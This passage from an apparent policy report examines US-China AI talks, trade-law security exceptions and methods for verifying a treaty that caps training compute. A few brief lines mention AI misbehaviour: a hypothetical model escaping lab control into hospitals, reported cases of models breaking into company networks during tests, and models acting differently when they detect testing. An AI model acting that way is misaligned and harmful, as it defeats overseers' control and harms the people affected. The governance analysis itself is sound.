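The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American officials told reporters beforehand that their technology controls were not up for negotiation. The Chinese foreign ministry said afterwards that its delegation had taken a stern position on American restrictions, while the White House mentioned China's misuse of AI in its account of the talks. On the same day, President Biden announced that the tariff on Chinese semiconductors would double to 50%. The talks produced no joint statement, and the two governments held no second round while Biden was in office.

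The Geneva talks are the best evidence for the linkage claim, since China raised the controls there and the talks produced no result. But six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi agreed even though the controls were still in force and he criticised American technology restrictions at the same meeting. The United States issued its next round of chip controls about two weeks later.

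Asia Times reported that China wanted the United States to roll back export controls when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Trump said he had discussed both AI guardrails and Nvidia's chips with Xi, and Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said it was up to China whether to buy the H200 chip (The Star, *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi*, 2026). The two governments agreed to set up shared guardrails for advanced models even though they hadn't settled their disputes over chip exports and access to computing (MLex, *US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models*, 2026).

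By September the same officials were handling both trade and AI. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September for trade talks and also "held dialogues on AI-related issues", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). China's commerce ministry called this the countries' first AI dialogue, apparently not counting the earlier talks in Geneva. Having trade officials run the AI talks makes it easy to link the two, because the official who wants a safety commitment can also offer a tariff cut.

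Xi then made a state visit to Washington. Roytburg describes looser chip controls as one of Xi's top requests that week. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese government's list of results. One point sets up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Another extends the results of the October 2025 trade talks in Kuala Lumpur, which included the United States' suspension of its ownership rule in return for Chinese minerals. Neither point mentions AI chips, and the AI point doesn't depend on the trade point.

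The U.S. and Chinese governments bargained over export controls, but they traded them for minerals, not for safety. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, also addressed the subjects separately. He told reporters that the United States should treat Chinese companies fairly, and in another remark that on AI the two countries should use their strengths "rather than guard against each other" (Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026)).

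The incident channel is modest. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has said which incidents would call for using it or what each side would have to report. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI.) China would presumably be expected to use the channel if a Chinese model escaped a laboratory's control and spread through American hospitals. It isn't clear that either side would have to use it if a model broke into one company's network during a test, as several American models did last summer.

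The clearest test of this question came in November. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Six days later, the Commerce Department announced the new chip rule, which took effect on 19 November, the day the two presidents met.

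Two days after China publicly threatened countermeasures, Xi told Trump that the countries should strengthen coordination against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). That account doesn't mention export controls. If China were making safety talks depend on the controls, this meeting would have been the time to refuse them.

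Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had also agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. He insisted this had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same interview he said the H200 would remain the best chip China could buy and that its remote access had been curtailed. Xinhua reports Xi's general remark about human control but no agreement on military decisions, so the two governments may have understood the conversation differently.

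The evidence suggests that China objects to the controls but discusses safety anyway. Official accounts are incomplete, and Xi may have pressed Trump about chips in private, as Roytburg's September report suggests he had done before. But if China were refusing to discuss safety until the controls were lifted, it would have to tell the United States, and it could hardly keep agreeing to new talks.

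The record doesn't refute a weaker version of the claim. China may be willing to talk without getting anything in return, but want chips in exchange for a promise to give something up. Nobody has tested this, because the United States hasn't asked for such a promise.

The United States would oppose a binding agreement even if it dropped every chip control, and it seems unlikely to seek one soon. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI policy "exactly where it is". *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he again opposed global regulation in Shenzhen. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue with China "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

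Specialists also point to obstacles that have little to do with trade. At a Brookings Institution discussion in October, James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said that arms control was not a suitable model for AI at this stage because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data required for such negotiations. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment hoped for something "short of cooperation" and suggested technical exchanges on how to test models that behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. The Chinese state newspaper China Daily quoted both in *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), but neither was repeating the Chinese position on chips.

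The controls may still do more harm later. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). If it collapses, the officials who run the AI dialogue will also be fighting over tariffs and minerals, and either side could easily cancel a meeting.

### Agreements without the two powers

Other governments can try to go ahead without them. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signers promised outside testing of models "where appropriate" and the sharing of alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

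The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Trade law isn't needed to explain the American absence, since the Trump administration opposes international rules on AI in general. China's absence is harder to explain, because in February 2025 it signed the declaration of an earlier AI summit in Paris, though the United States and Britain refused to. The American chip controls were already more than two years old, so they can't be enough to keep China away from a European initiative.

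The Paris Call also shows how little governments promise even when the United States and China aren't taking part. Canada and France could have agreed on a limit for dangerous training without considering whether China would get H200 chips in return. They instead agreed to allow tests "where appropriate", which leaves each signatory to decide when to allow one.

### Security carve-outs in AI law

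That wording is close to what the third claim predicts, that governments will want to judge for themselves when an AI agreement binds them. Most existing AI instruments go further and include a security carve-out, a clause that removes national security or military activity from their scope. Unlike a state that relies on Article XXI, a state covered by a carve-out doesn't have to invoke or prove anything, because the rules never applied to the excluded activity.

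The Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it that day. The treaty requires governments to make sure that AI is compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still comply with international law. The treaty excludes national defence completely.

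If an intelligence agency uses AI to pick out suspects from phone records, its government can decline to apply the AI treaty to that system, though other human rights treaties still bind the government. If an army uses similar software to choose targets, the AI treaty does not apply at all.

The EU's AI Act, also from 2024, excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private company. The word "exclusively" narrows the exclusion. A face-recognition system that a defence ministry uses only to guard its bases is outside the Act, but police who borrow it to search a crowd have to follow the Act. A commercial model that an army also uses stays covered.

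The UN General Assembly also treats military and non-military AI separately. In March 2024 it adopted a US-proposed resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and in July a Chinese-proposed one on helping poorer countries develop the technology. Both cover only non-military AI, as does the scientific panel on AI that the Assembly set up in 2025. The Assembly addresses military AI in other resolutions, which don't limit what armies may do.

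A carve-out of this kind would leave a serious gap in an AI safety agreement. A model that can design a pathogen is as dangerous in a defence laboratory as in a company's data centre, and a military project is more likely to be secret. A company could also escape the rules by training its next model under a defence contract. If governments insisted on the usual carve-out, an agreement to cap training might cover chatbots but not the systems its drafters feared most.

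Governments do ask for this freedom, but it is much less clear that they learned to do so from trade law. The Council of Europe's founding statute has excluded defence from its work since 1949, and the Council's AI treaty repeats that rule. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, so the AI Act could not have covered it fully. These exclusions would probably look the same without Article XXI.

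Arms control is stronger evidence against the third claim. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has no exception for armies, because it is meant to restrain them. It bans chemical weapons even in wartime and lets inspectors into military sites. The United States, Britain and France had relied on a security exception in trade for more than forty years, yet they all joined the convention and accepted much less freedom than they had claimed over trade in goods such as steel.

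That treaty does allow a state to withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The decision is self-judging, but the state must give 90 days' notice and explain its reasons. It can't stay in the treaty and exempt itself from the ban, even temporarily. In Lima, the United States and China also reached an understanding on military uses of AI and, if Bessent is right, they reached another in Shenzhen. These understandings are vague and easy to break, but they don't exempt the military.

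### How an exit can help

The third claim also assumes that a treaty with an exit is worse than one without. That isn't obviously true, because a government that fears being trapped may refuse to sign.

Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, modeled this problem mathematically. Two governments trade year after year. Both do better if both keep trade open than if both protect their industries, but each does best if it protects its own industry while the other stays open. Normally the threat of future retaliation deters them from doing this. In some years, though, a shock that neither government can predict, such as a surge of imports, makes companies demand protection so strongly that a government would break the agreement even if that ended it for good.

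An escape clause lets a government break the rules for a while, pay a penalty and come back. Suppose the penalty is 10 and the future benefits of the agreement are worth 25 to each government. If a government would gain 6 this year by breaking the rules, it complies. If it would gain 18, it pays the 10, protects its industry and returns the next year. If the penalty were 40 and a government stood to gain 50, it would leave the agreement, because staying is worth only 25.

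If the penalty for using the escape clause is too high, governments abandon the agreement in a bad year, and if it is too low, they use the clause so often that the agreement achieves little. With a suitable penalty, the clause also makes the agreement easier to reach, since governments bargain less fiercely over terms they can later set aside if they accept the penalty. Rosendorff and Milner even argue that many trade agreements would never have been politically viable without an escape clause.

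Their evidence for this is only suggestive. They point out that trade and exchange-rate agreements, where domestic pressure is hard to predict, often have escape clauses, and that the heaviest users of them are democracies, where a shock can cost leaders their jobs. They leave a proper test to others. Also, the pressure in their model comes from companies that want protection, not from a government's fear of attack.

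Still, the theory helps explain what is wrong with Article XXI. Rosendorff and Milner count the national security exception among the GATT's escape clauses. A country that uses the ordinary safeguard clause to protect an industry from a surge of imports generally has to compensate its partners or accept retaliation, but a country that succeeds with a security defence has to do neither. The model predicts that governments will overuse an escape clause that has no penalty, and they have used this one much more since about 2017.

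Governments rarely used the national security exception in 1960, even though the formal penalty for using it was no greater than it is now. Embarrassment and the risk that others would follow their example seem to have held them back. A new AI agreement couldn't count on that kind of restraint, because it would have no history of governments using its exception sparingly.

### An agreement worth 4 a year

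A numerical example shows when an exit makes an AI agreement worth signing. Suppose two states agree to cap the compute that anyone may use to train a single model. In a normal year, each state gains 4 from the agreement because dangerous models are less likely. One year in five brings a crisis, such as a war scare or the discovery that a third country has built something threatening. Each state loses 30 if it keeps to the cap in a crisis year. A state that stays out of the agreement gets zero.

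Without an exit, each state expects 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 30, or −2.8 a year, so it won't sign. With an exit, both states suspend the cap in a crisis and get zero that year. Each then expects 0.8 × 4, or 3.2 a year, so both sign, and the cap holds four years in five.

The exit also creates a risk that the partner will claim a crisis when there isn't one. Suppose it does this in a share *q* of normal years and uses the time to train a model above the cap. In each of those years, the honest state loses 10 instead of gaining 4, a difference of 14. Its expected value is then 0.8(4 − 14*q*).

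| Share of normal years with a false claim | Value to the honest state, per year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 |
| 0.1 | 2.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.29 | about 0 |
| 0.4 | −1.3 |

The agreement stays worth signing until the partner lies in about 29% of normal years. This high threshold favours exits only if each lie does limited harm. If a false claim does 100 units of harm to the honest state instead of 10, because the partner gains a lasting military lead, the agreement loses its value when *q* reaches only 0.04, or one normal year in 26.

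Catching false claims makes the agreement much more valuable to the honest state. For example, if its partner lies in 40% of normal years, the agreement is worth −1.3 to the honest state. If inspectors expose half of those lies before they do any harm, the value rises to about 1. It would rise further if the partner lied less often because it expected to be caught.

A penalty could serve the same purpose, as it does in Rosendorff and Milner's model. Suppose each use of the exit carries a penalty of 12. A state in a real crisis will accept the penalty, because complying would leave it 30 worse off, but a state that would gain only 8 by lying won't use the exit. The agreement is then worth 3.2 − 2.4, or 0.8 a year, which is small but positive, and nobody has to work out who is telling the truth.

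A penalty for using the security exception works only if a state would gain less from a false claim than it would lose in a real crisis without the exception. If a year of secret training is worth 40 to a state, the penalty must exceed 40 to deter a false claim, but it would then also deter honest use of the exception in any crisis that would do less harm than the penalty. A steel tariff rarely benefits a country that much, which may be why penalties suit trade. A lead in advanced AI could be worth far more, so an AI agreement would have to rely mostly on checking whether claims are true.

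*Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause* (Bagwell and Staiger 2004) studies trade agreements in which each government knows what political pressure it faces and its partners don't. Security claims are an extreme case of this gap in information. Everyone can see whether a war has broken out, but if a state says its spies have found a secret AI project abroad, its partners have to take its word. The state will be reluctant to show them the evidence, and Article XXI(a) of the GATT gives it the right to keep that evidence secret.

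Who may judge a security claim therefore matters more for an AI agreement than whether the agreement has an exception. Outside review, like the review WTO panels apply to claimed emergencies, would expose at least the crudest lies. If negotiators instead adopted the American reading of Article XXI, which rules out review, a cautious government would have to assume that its partner could lie as often as it liked, and would be right not to sign.

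The theory also assumes that using the escape clause does little permanent harm, which fits AI less well than trade. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, a government that uses the clause goes back to cooperating the next year. A country can lift a tariff, but one that suspends a cap for a year and trains a more powerful model still has the model when the crisis ends. If the agreement required it to delete the weights, its partners would need a way to know that it hadn't kept a copy.

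## Do they make an AI safety agreement harder to verify?

Security exceptions could make it harder to check whether states are complying with an AI safety agreement, because they let governments keep information secret and help them defend export controls that make chips harder to track. But the methods for checking are immature, and much of the difficulty would remain even without these exceptions.

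### What an inspector has to find out

An inspector policing a cap on training compute needs to know where the chips are, what they are running, and what the resulting models can do. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examine much the same questions, assuming that the cheater is a well-funded state. They think governments with enough political will could probably verify many agreements even at short notice, although most of the methods they describe need years of research.

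The simplest way to locate chips is to keep a registry that gives every advanced chip an identity number and records each owner and each move, from the factory to the scrapyard. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 hardware-level governance mechanisms and classes registries as "near-term", meaning they need engineering work but no new science. Registering new chips is practical because a few factories make nearly all of them. For chips already sold, the registry would depend on owners to report them.

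A registry records where a chip should be, and a location check tests whether it is there. The chip holds a secret key, and a server in a known place sends it a challenge that only a chip with that key can answer. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the round-trip time limits how far away the chip can be. A chip in Beijing, about 4,300 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, can't answer a server there in less than about 29 milliseconds. If the reply takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 750 kilometres of the server.

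*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that a rudimentary location check already works on Nvidia's H100 chip and that Nvidia is developing its own version. It cites estimates of under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. The check doesn't work while a chip is stored in a warehouse, and a cheater who extracts the chip's key can respond to the check from anywhere.

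On-site inspection is the most mature verification method. Inspectors count the chips, check serial numbers against the registry and install cameras. Ansari rates this method as ready now, and Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often replace technology that doesn't work yet.

On-site inspection takes a lot of staff, though, and a determined cheat can fool the inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 American indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege a scheme in which servers went to China illegally and non-working replicas, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, were left for inspectors to find. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Inspectors could have caught this by testing whether the machines worked.

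Even a perfect count wouldn't show whether a data centre was training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Software can often use power use and network traffic data to tell the two apart. Ansari cites programs that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested them on operators who disguise their work.

Inspectors could instead ask the operator to show how it used its chips. Ten thousand chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the operator's logs cover 7 million of them, and inspectors confirm the logs by rerunning a random sample of the jobs, only 200,000 chip-hours are unaccounted for, too few to train a leading model. Inspectors would have to rerun the jobs on computers that both sides trust not to leak the operator's secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

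On-chip mechanisms would reduce the need for all this by building the check into the hardware. A meter could count the operations a chip performs, or a second processor in a sealed case could monitor the chip and wipe its secrets if anyone opened the case. The H100 already has counters, but Nvidia built them to find faults, and an operator can access them through the chip's software. Ansari says secure metering is still at the research stage and quotes an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, plus four more years before enough data centres have the new chips. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about one version of the second processor. They think engineers could design and test it in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

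Inspectors would have to test a model to learn what it can do, for example by checking how much it helps with making a pathogen. They would also need to be sure that the model they tested was the one the developer used. A developer doesn't want to hand over its weights, and the inspectors don't want to reveal their questions in advance. A trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that runs only the code both sides have approved, could solve this in principle. But the versions Ansari reviewed couldn't yet protect work spread over many chips, as the largest models require, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could resist a government that has physical possession of them.

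### How many chips does a secret training run need?

An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but in training it spends much of its time waiting for data, so this estimate assumes 40% of that rate. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, it performs 0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 × 10⁶, or about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations. Finishing a training run of 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that American rules have used, in that time would take about 29,000 chips.

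Whether outsiders would notice 29,000 chips depends mainly on power and cooling. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate that satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. The table applies that ratio to runs of different sizes and compares their chip counts with the paper's worldwide count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips, treating all chips as H100s for simplicity.

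| Operations in the run | Chips needed for 100 days | Power | Share of the world's AI chips | Would satellites reliably spot it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 290 MW | 1.4% | Yes |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 29 MW | 0.14% | Yes, if the chips are in one place |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 3 MW | 0.014% | No |

A patient cheat could do better than the table suggests. Ten thousand chips, at the edge of what satellites can find, would finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 290 days. Six sites with 5,000 chips each could do it in under 100 days if they worked together efficiently, and methods for training across distant sites are improving. Chips twice as fast would halve all the chip counts.

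These figures became more worrying on 4 December 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of these models had advanced the frontier, and some used far less compute than 10²⁶ operations. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. A country that obeyed a cap of 10²⁶ operations could therefore still build models close to the best of 2026 without hiding anything.

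McCandlish said that since June Anthropic had recommended 10²⁵ as the threshold for regulating large developers. A treaty could adopt the same figure, but a run of that size needs only 2,900 chips. The lower cap covers more of the dangerous models but makes cheating much harder to detect. More generally, Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as the threshold falls, inspectors will still be able to monitor declared data centres and track new chips, at a higher cost, but will lose the ability to find hidden data centres.

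In *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that it covers only "most" models, so the strongest, Mythos and Fable, may have used more compute. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and the methods of 2026 are three times as efficient, Nesov reasoned, a copycat would still need 10²⁶. Those numbers are guesses. But if efficiency kept tripling every year, the same model would need only 10²⁵ operations a little over two years later, so on Nesov's figures counting chips would help for only a few years.

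Inspectors would then have to rely more on measuring the models themselves. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. A company would pass each limit only once it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss figures in response but warned that loss has drawbacks as a basis for limits. Pretraining loss doesn't depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, so a developer could make a model much more capable without changing its loss. A foreign inspector would also need access inside the company to confirm that the reported loss was genuine.

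### Chips that nobody has counted

A cap on training is only as reliable as the chip count used to verify it, and export controls make that count less accurate by encouraging smuggling and separate national production. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, 1.12 million have Chinese owners and 3.36 million belong to small known companies and unknown owners. Most of these owners are probably not hiding anything, but even a count that was 99.8% complete would miss about 40,000 chips, more than enough for a training run of 10²⁶ floating-point operations.

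Smuggled chips are the most likely to be missing from the list. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. If those sales had been legal, Nvidia and its distributors would have had invoices for most of the chips. A Chinese company that bought them through a front company in Malaysia has no such records. If it registered the chips, it would expose its supplier and might lose them. The Chinese government might not know how many smuggled chips there were, even if it was honest about what it did know.

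An agreement could partly solve this with an amnesty, in which owners register their chips by a set date and the United States promises not to punish them or their suppliers. That would be awkward for American prosecutors, but it would do less harm than basing an agreement on a false count.

Separate chip production is a longer-lasting problem. As long as nearly all advanced chips come from TSMC in Taiwan, inspectors can count them at the factory gate. The American controls gave Chinese customers a strong reason to buy from Huawei and other domestic designers, whose chips increasingly come from factories in China. Inspectors would need access to those factories too, and China has never agreed to that. The controls are not the only cause, because China was trying to make its own chips long before 2022. Controls on chipmaking machines have also slowed that effort. Ansari still warns that production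 may spread to more countries around the time the best on-chip mechanisms are ready, which would leave little time to use them.

The controls also make those mechanisms harder to design. The United States and China would each worry that the other had put a back door in any device that monitored its chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, the last of a series of reports on such devices, suggest that the two sides could design them together, or fit each chip with two security processors, one from each side, that must agree before the chip works. Inspectors would also test a random sample of finished devices. If a cheater slipped 1,000 altered devices into production and inspectors tested one in every 1,000 devices, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of testing at least one altered device.

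Joint design means sharing detailed knowledge of how to build and protect an advanced chip. American engineers might need an export licence just to explain a design choice to their Chinese colleagues. The United States could grant the licence if it decided that verification was worth giving away some of the knowledge its export controls protect.

Export controls cause all of this harm, and the United States would probably keep them even without Article XXI, so the exception is only a small part of the reason chips go uncounted.

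### What the controls could contribute

Export controls also produce records that could help verify a treaty. A licence application names the chip, the quantity and the buyer, which allowed a congressional committee to publish the number of chips that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had approved for China. Foreign data centres with a special American authorisation must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Officials could also record the serial numbers of H200s bound for China when the chips pass through the United States for testing.

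The controls have also created demand for location checks. The Chip Security Act, a bill that would make the Commerce Department require them for exported AI chips, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. Congress is worried about smuggling, but checks for an AI treaty would use much the same chip software and network of servers. Avellar and Grunewald argue that export enforcement lets governments test methods that international agreements may later need. That seems right, and it matters because few governments would otherwise pay for this equipment years before any agreement existed.

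Export records are less useful for verification than the technology. An export licence covers chips that leave the United States, while a treaty would also have to count the millions that stay there. American records also leave out chips made and sold in China. Even for exports, Avellar and Grunewald find that tracing chips through documents works mainly for direct sales, because a foreign reseller can pass the chips on to companies whose records BIS can't see. BIS has also struggled with a small budget and outdated technology.

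Some of the methods would have to change before China could accept them. Avellar and Grunewald propose a random return request, in which BIS picks a serial number and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to deliver that chip to an American embassy or consulate. An owner in Singapore could do this only if the chip was nearby. The test is clever and cheap, but in an agreement between equals, American companies would also have to deliver chips to Chinese consulates, which Congress would surely refuse. A neutral agency would have to collect the chips instead.

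There is also evidence that the controls have made location checks less acceptable to some of the people who would have to agree to them. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip had a back door, citing calls in Congress for chips that report their location. Nvidia denied this. If location checks had first been proposed as part of a mutual agreement, China might still have been suspicious, but it would have had the right to check American chips in return.

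### A right to say nothing

Article XXI(a) of the GATT is a more direct obstacle because it lets a member withhold any information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. In 1982 the GATT's members decided that governments should inform one another of their security measures as fully as possible, but still allowed them to withhold information under Article XXI(a).

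If an AI safety agreement contained the same clause, a government could use it to block inspections. For example, inspectors might learn that a military laboratory has 30,000 advanced chips and ask what they are used for. The government could reply that answering would harm its security, and the clause would require no further explanation. The inspectors would then be unable to tell whether the chips were being used to break codes, which the agreement allows, or to train a model above the cap, which it forbids. Governments would have the best excuse for secrecy about military chips, which are the ones inspectors most need to ask about.

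Article XXI(a) applies only to duties under the GATT, so it gives states no right to withhold information under a separate AI treaty. A state would have that right only if negotiators copied the clause into the treaty or the state got the same freedom some other way.

American practice suggests that governments will try to limit inspections on national security grounds. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, gets wider access under a standard agreement called the Additional Protocol, but the American version excludes activities "with direct national security significance". The American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, though the convention itself gives no such right. Neither provision comes from trade law, so a ban on copying Article XXI(a)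 into an AI safety agreement wouldn't be enough to keep similar exceptions out.

How much a national security exclusion weakens verification depends on who else gets one. The IAEA can tolerate the American exclusion because everyone knows that the United States has nuclear weapons, and the inspections exist to stop other countries from building them. States without nuclear weapons get no such exclusion. An AI agreement between the United States and China would be useless if both had this exclusion, since each would be joining mainly to learn what the other was doing.

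### Data that can't leave and code that nobody may demand

Inspectors also need to take evidence away and study it. A data centre's logs may contain customers' personal information or details of important industries, and data localization laws could keep the logs in the country. Under China's rules, an inspector might have to wait for the government being inspected to approve the export of a copy. Article XXI adds little to this problem, because China and the United States have made each other few promises about data.

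Chemical weapons inspections show that verification can still work when evidence has to stay in the country. The American law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids sending samples taken in the United States to a foreign laboratory, much as data localization laws forbid sending data abroad. The ban weakens inspections because outside laboratories can't check the results, but inspectors can still analyse samples on the spot. AI inspectors could likewise study logs inside the country on equipment they brought with them, if the agreement let them take their conclusions home.

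Several trade agreements also limit when a government may demand source code. Software companies wanted these clauses because they feared that governments would pass their code to local competitors. Article 14.17 of the CPTPP, the Pacific trade pact, bars a member from requiring access to the source code of software owned by a company from another member as a condition of importing, selling or using the software. For example, Canada can't insist on seeing the source code of a Japanese company's AI model before allowing its sale.

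The CPTPP clause covers only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure. It also lets a government require changes to the code to comply with the law. The USMCA, between the United States, Mexico and Canada, has a broader ban in Article 19.16, which also protects algorithms expressed in source code. But it lets a regulator or court demand the code for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against disclosure.

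A Canadian regulator that suspected people were using an American model to help make weapons could therefore ask for its code. Its legal case would be weaker if it demanded the code of every new model before release, because a blanket rule is hard to describe as a specific examination. This limits safety regulators, who would rather examine a model before it causes harm.

But these clauses matter less for a treaty on dangerous AI than their critics might expect. They protect only foreign companies, so they don't stop the United States from demanding code from Anthropic or OpenAI and sharing it with inspectors. No trade agreement with such a clause binds both the United States and China. RCEP, which China belongs to, mentions source code only as a subject for discussion, and in October 2023 the United States withdrew its support for a WTO rule on source code. Countries that share such a clause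 could also agree that a new treaty overrides it.

An inspector also needs other evidence more than source code. The code that trains a model may be fairly short, and it doesn't reveal what the finished model can do. The model's abilities depend on its weights, and it is unclear whether the USMCA's protection of algorithms extends to them. An inspector could learn more by testing the model, which none of these clauses forbids.

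The security exception could also help the regulator. The exceptions in the CPTPP and the USMCA don't list the circumstances in which they apply, so although a state can use them to withhold information, a government that feared a model was dangerous could also invoke them to justify demanding its code.

### How nuclear and chemical inspectors handle secrets

Arms inspectors have dealt with secrets for decades, mostly through managed access, rules that let the host hide what the inspectors don't need to see. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can ask for a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, including a military base. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to checking whether banned substances are present. It may let inspectors choose rooms at random to inspect instead of opening all of them.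 But if it keeps them out of any area, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying.

Article XXI(a) differs mostly in lacking that last duty. Under the chemical convention, a host that covers a radar set may have to prove in some other way that the room contains no nerve gas. Article XXI(a) lets a state withhold information without offering any other proof. The Additional Protocol takes the same approach as the chemical convention. A state may ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets or information that would help someone build a nuclear bomb, but the arrangements must still let the IAEA get credible assurance that there is no undeclared nuclear material.

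Much of this would also work in data centres. An operator could cover the labels that identify its customers while inspectors counted chips, as Russian and American inspectors counted covered warheads under the New START treaty. Inspectors could pick racks at random. A defence ministry that refused to reveal what its chips were running could let inspectors measure the power and network traffic instead, or cut the high-speed links that a large training run needs. The agreement could also copy the confidentiality rules, which penalise inspectors for leaking what they have seen.

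The Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection timetable would work poorly for AI. In a challenge inspection, the host may delay access to the site for up to 108 hours after the team reaches the country. This delay can be acceptable at a chemical plant because nerve agents leave traces that are hard to clean up. But a data centre operator can stop a training run in seconds and copy the weights to another site within hours. Data centres would therefore need cameras or meters that run all the time, with visits to check that nobody has tampered with them.

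Chemical weapons inspectors' strongest tool is also largely untested, since no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. The threat of one may have deterred cheating, but members also seem to have been afraid of provoking one another. Access to declared sites isn't enough if the important ones are undeclared. Avellar and Grunewald note that the IAEA was inspecting facilities in Iraq in the 1980s and still missed the country's secret weapons programme. The agency now combines information about each country as a whole, and an AI inspectorate would have to do the same, using data on chip sales and electricity use and reports from whistleblowers.

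AI companies are already experimenting with something like managed access. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announced a plan to embed outside evaluators who can see about as much as the company's own risk assessment teams. METR, an evaluation organisation, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and described the process in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information before publication, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that material had been removed and say whether its findings depended on that material.

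This is a fair compromise for a company that has invited its inspectors in. Readers have to trust METR, but METR saw the evidence. Rival states would worry about the inspectors themselves. In 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to spy on the Iraqi military, confirming Iraq's accusations. A Chinese engineer who learned an efficient training method during an inspection in California would still know it after returning to Beijing, where confidentiality rules would be hard to enforce.

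Nuclear scientists have worked on a way around this. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed equipment that could measure the plutonium in a sealed container and show only a green or red light. Inspectors would learn whether the plutonium met the agreed standard, but nothing about the weapon's design. The three parties built working prototypes but never put them into use. The AI equivalent would be a sealed computer that tested a model or checked a training log and reported only whether it complied. Engineers would first have to build protected computing that works across thousands of chips and that both governments trust.

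## Could the exceptions help a safety agreement work?

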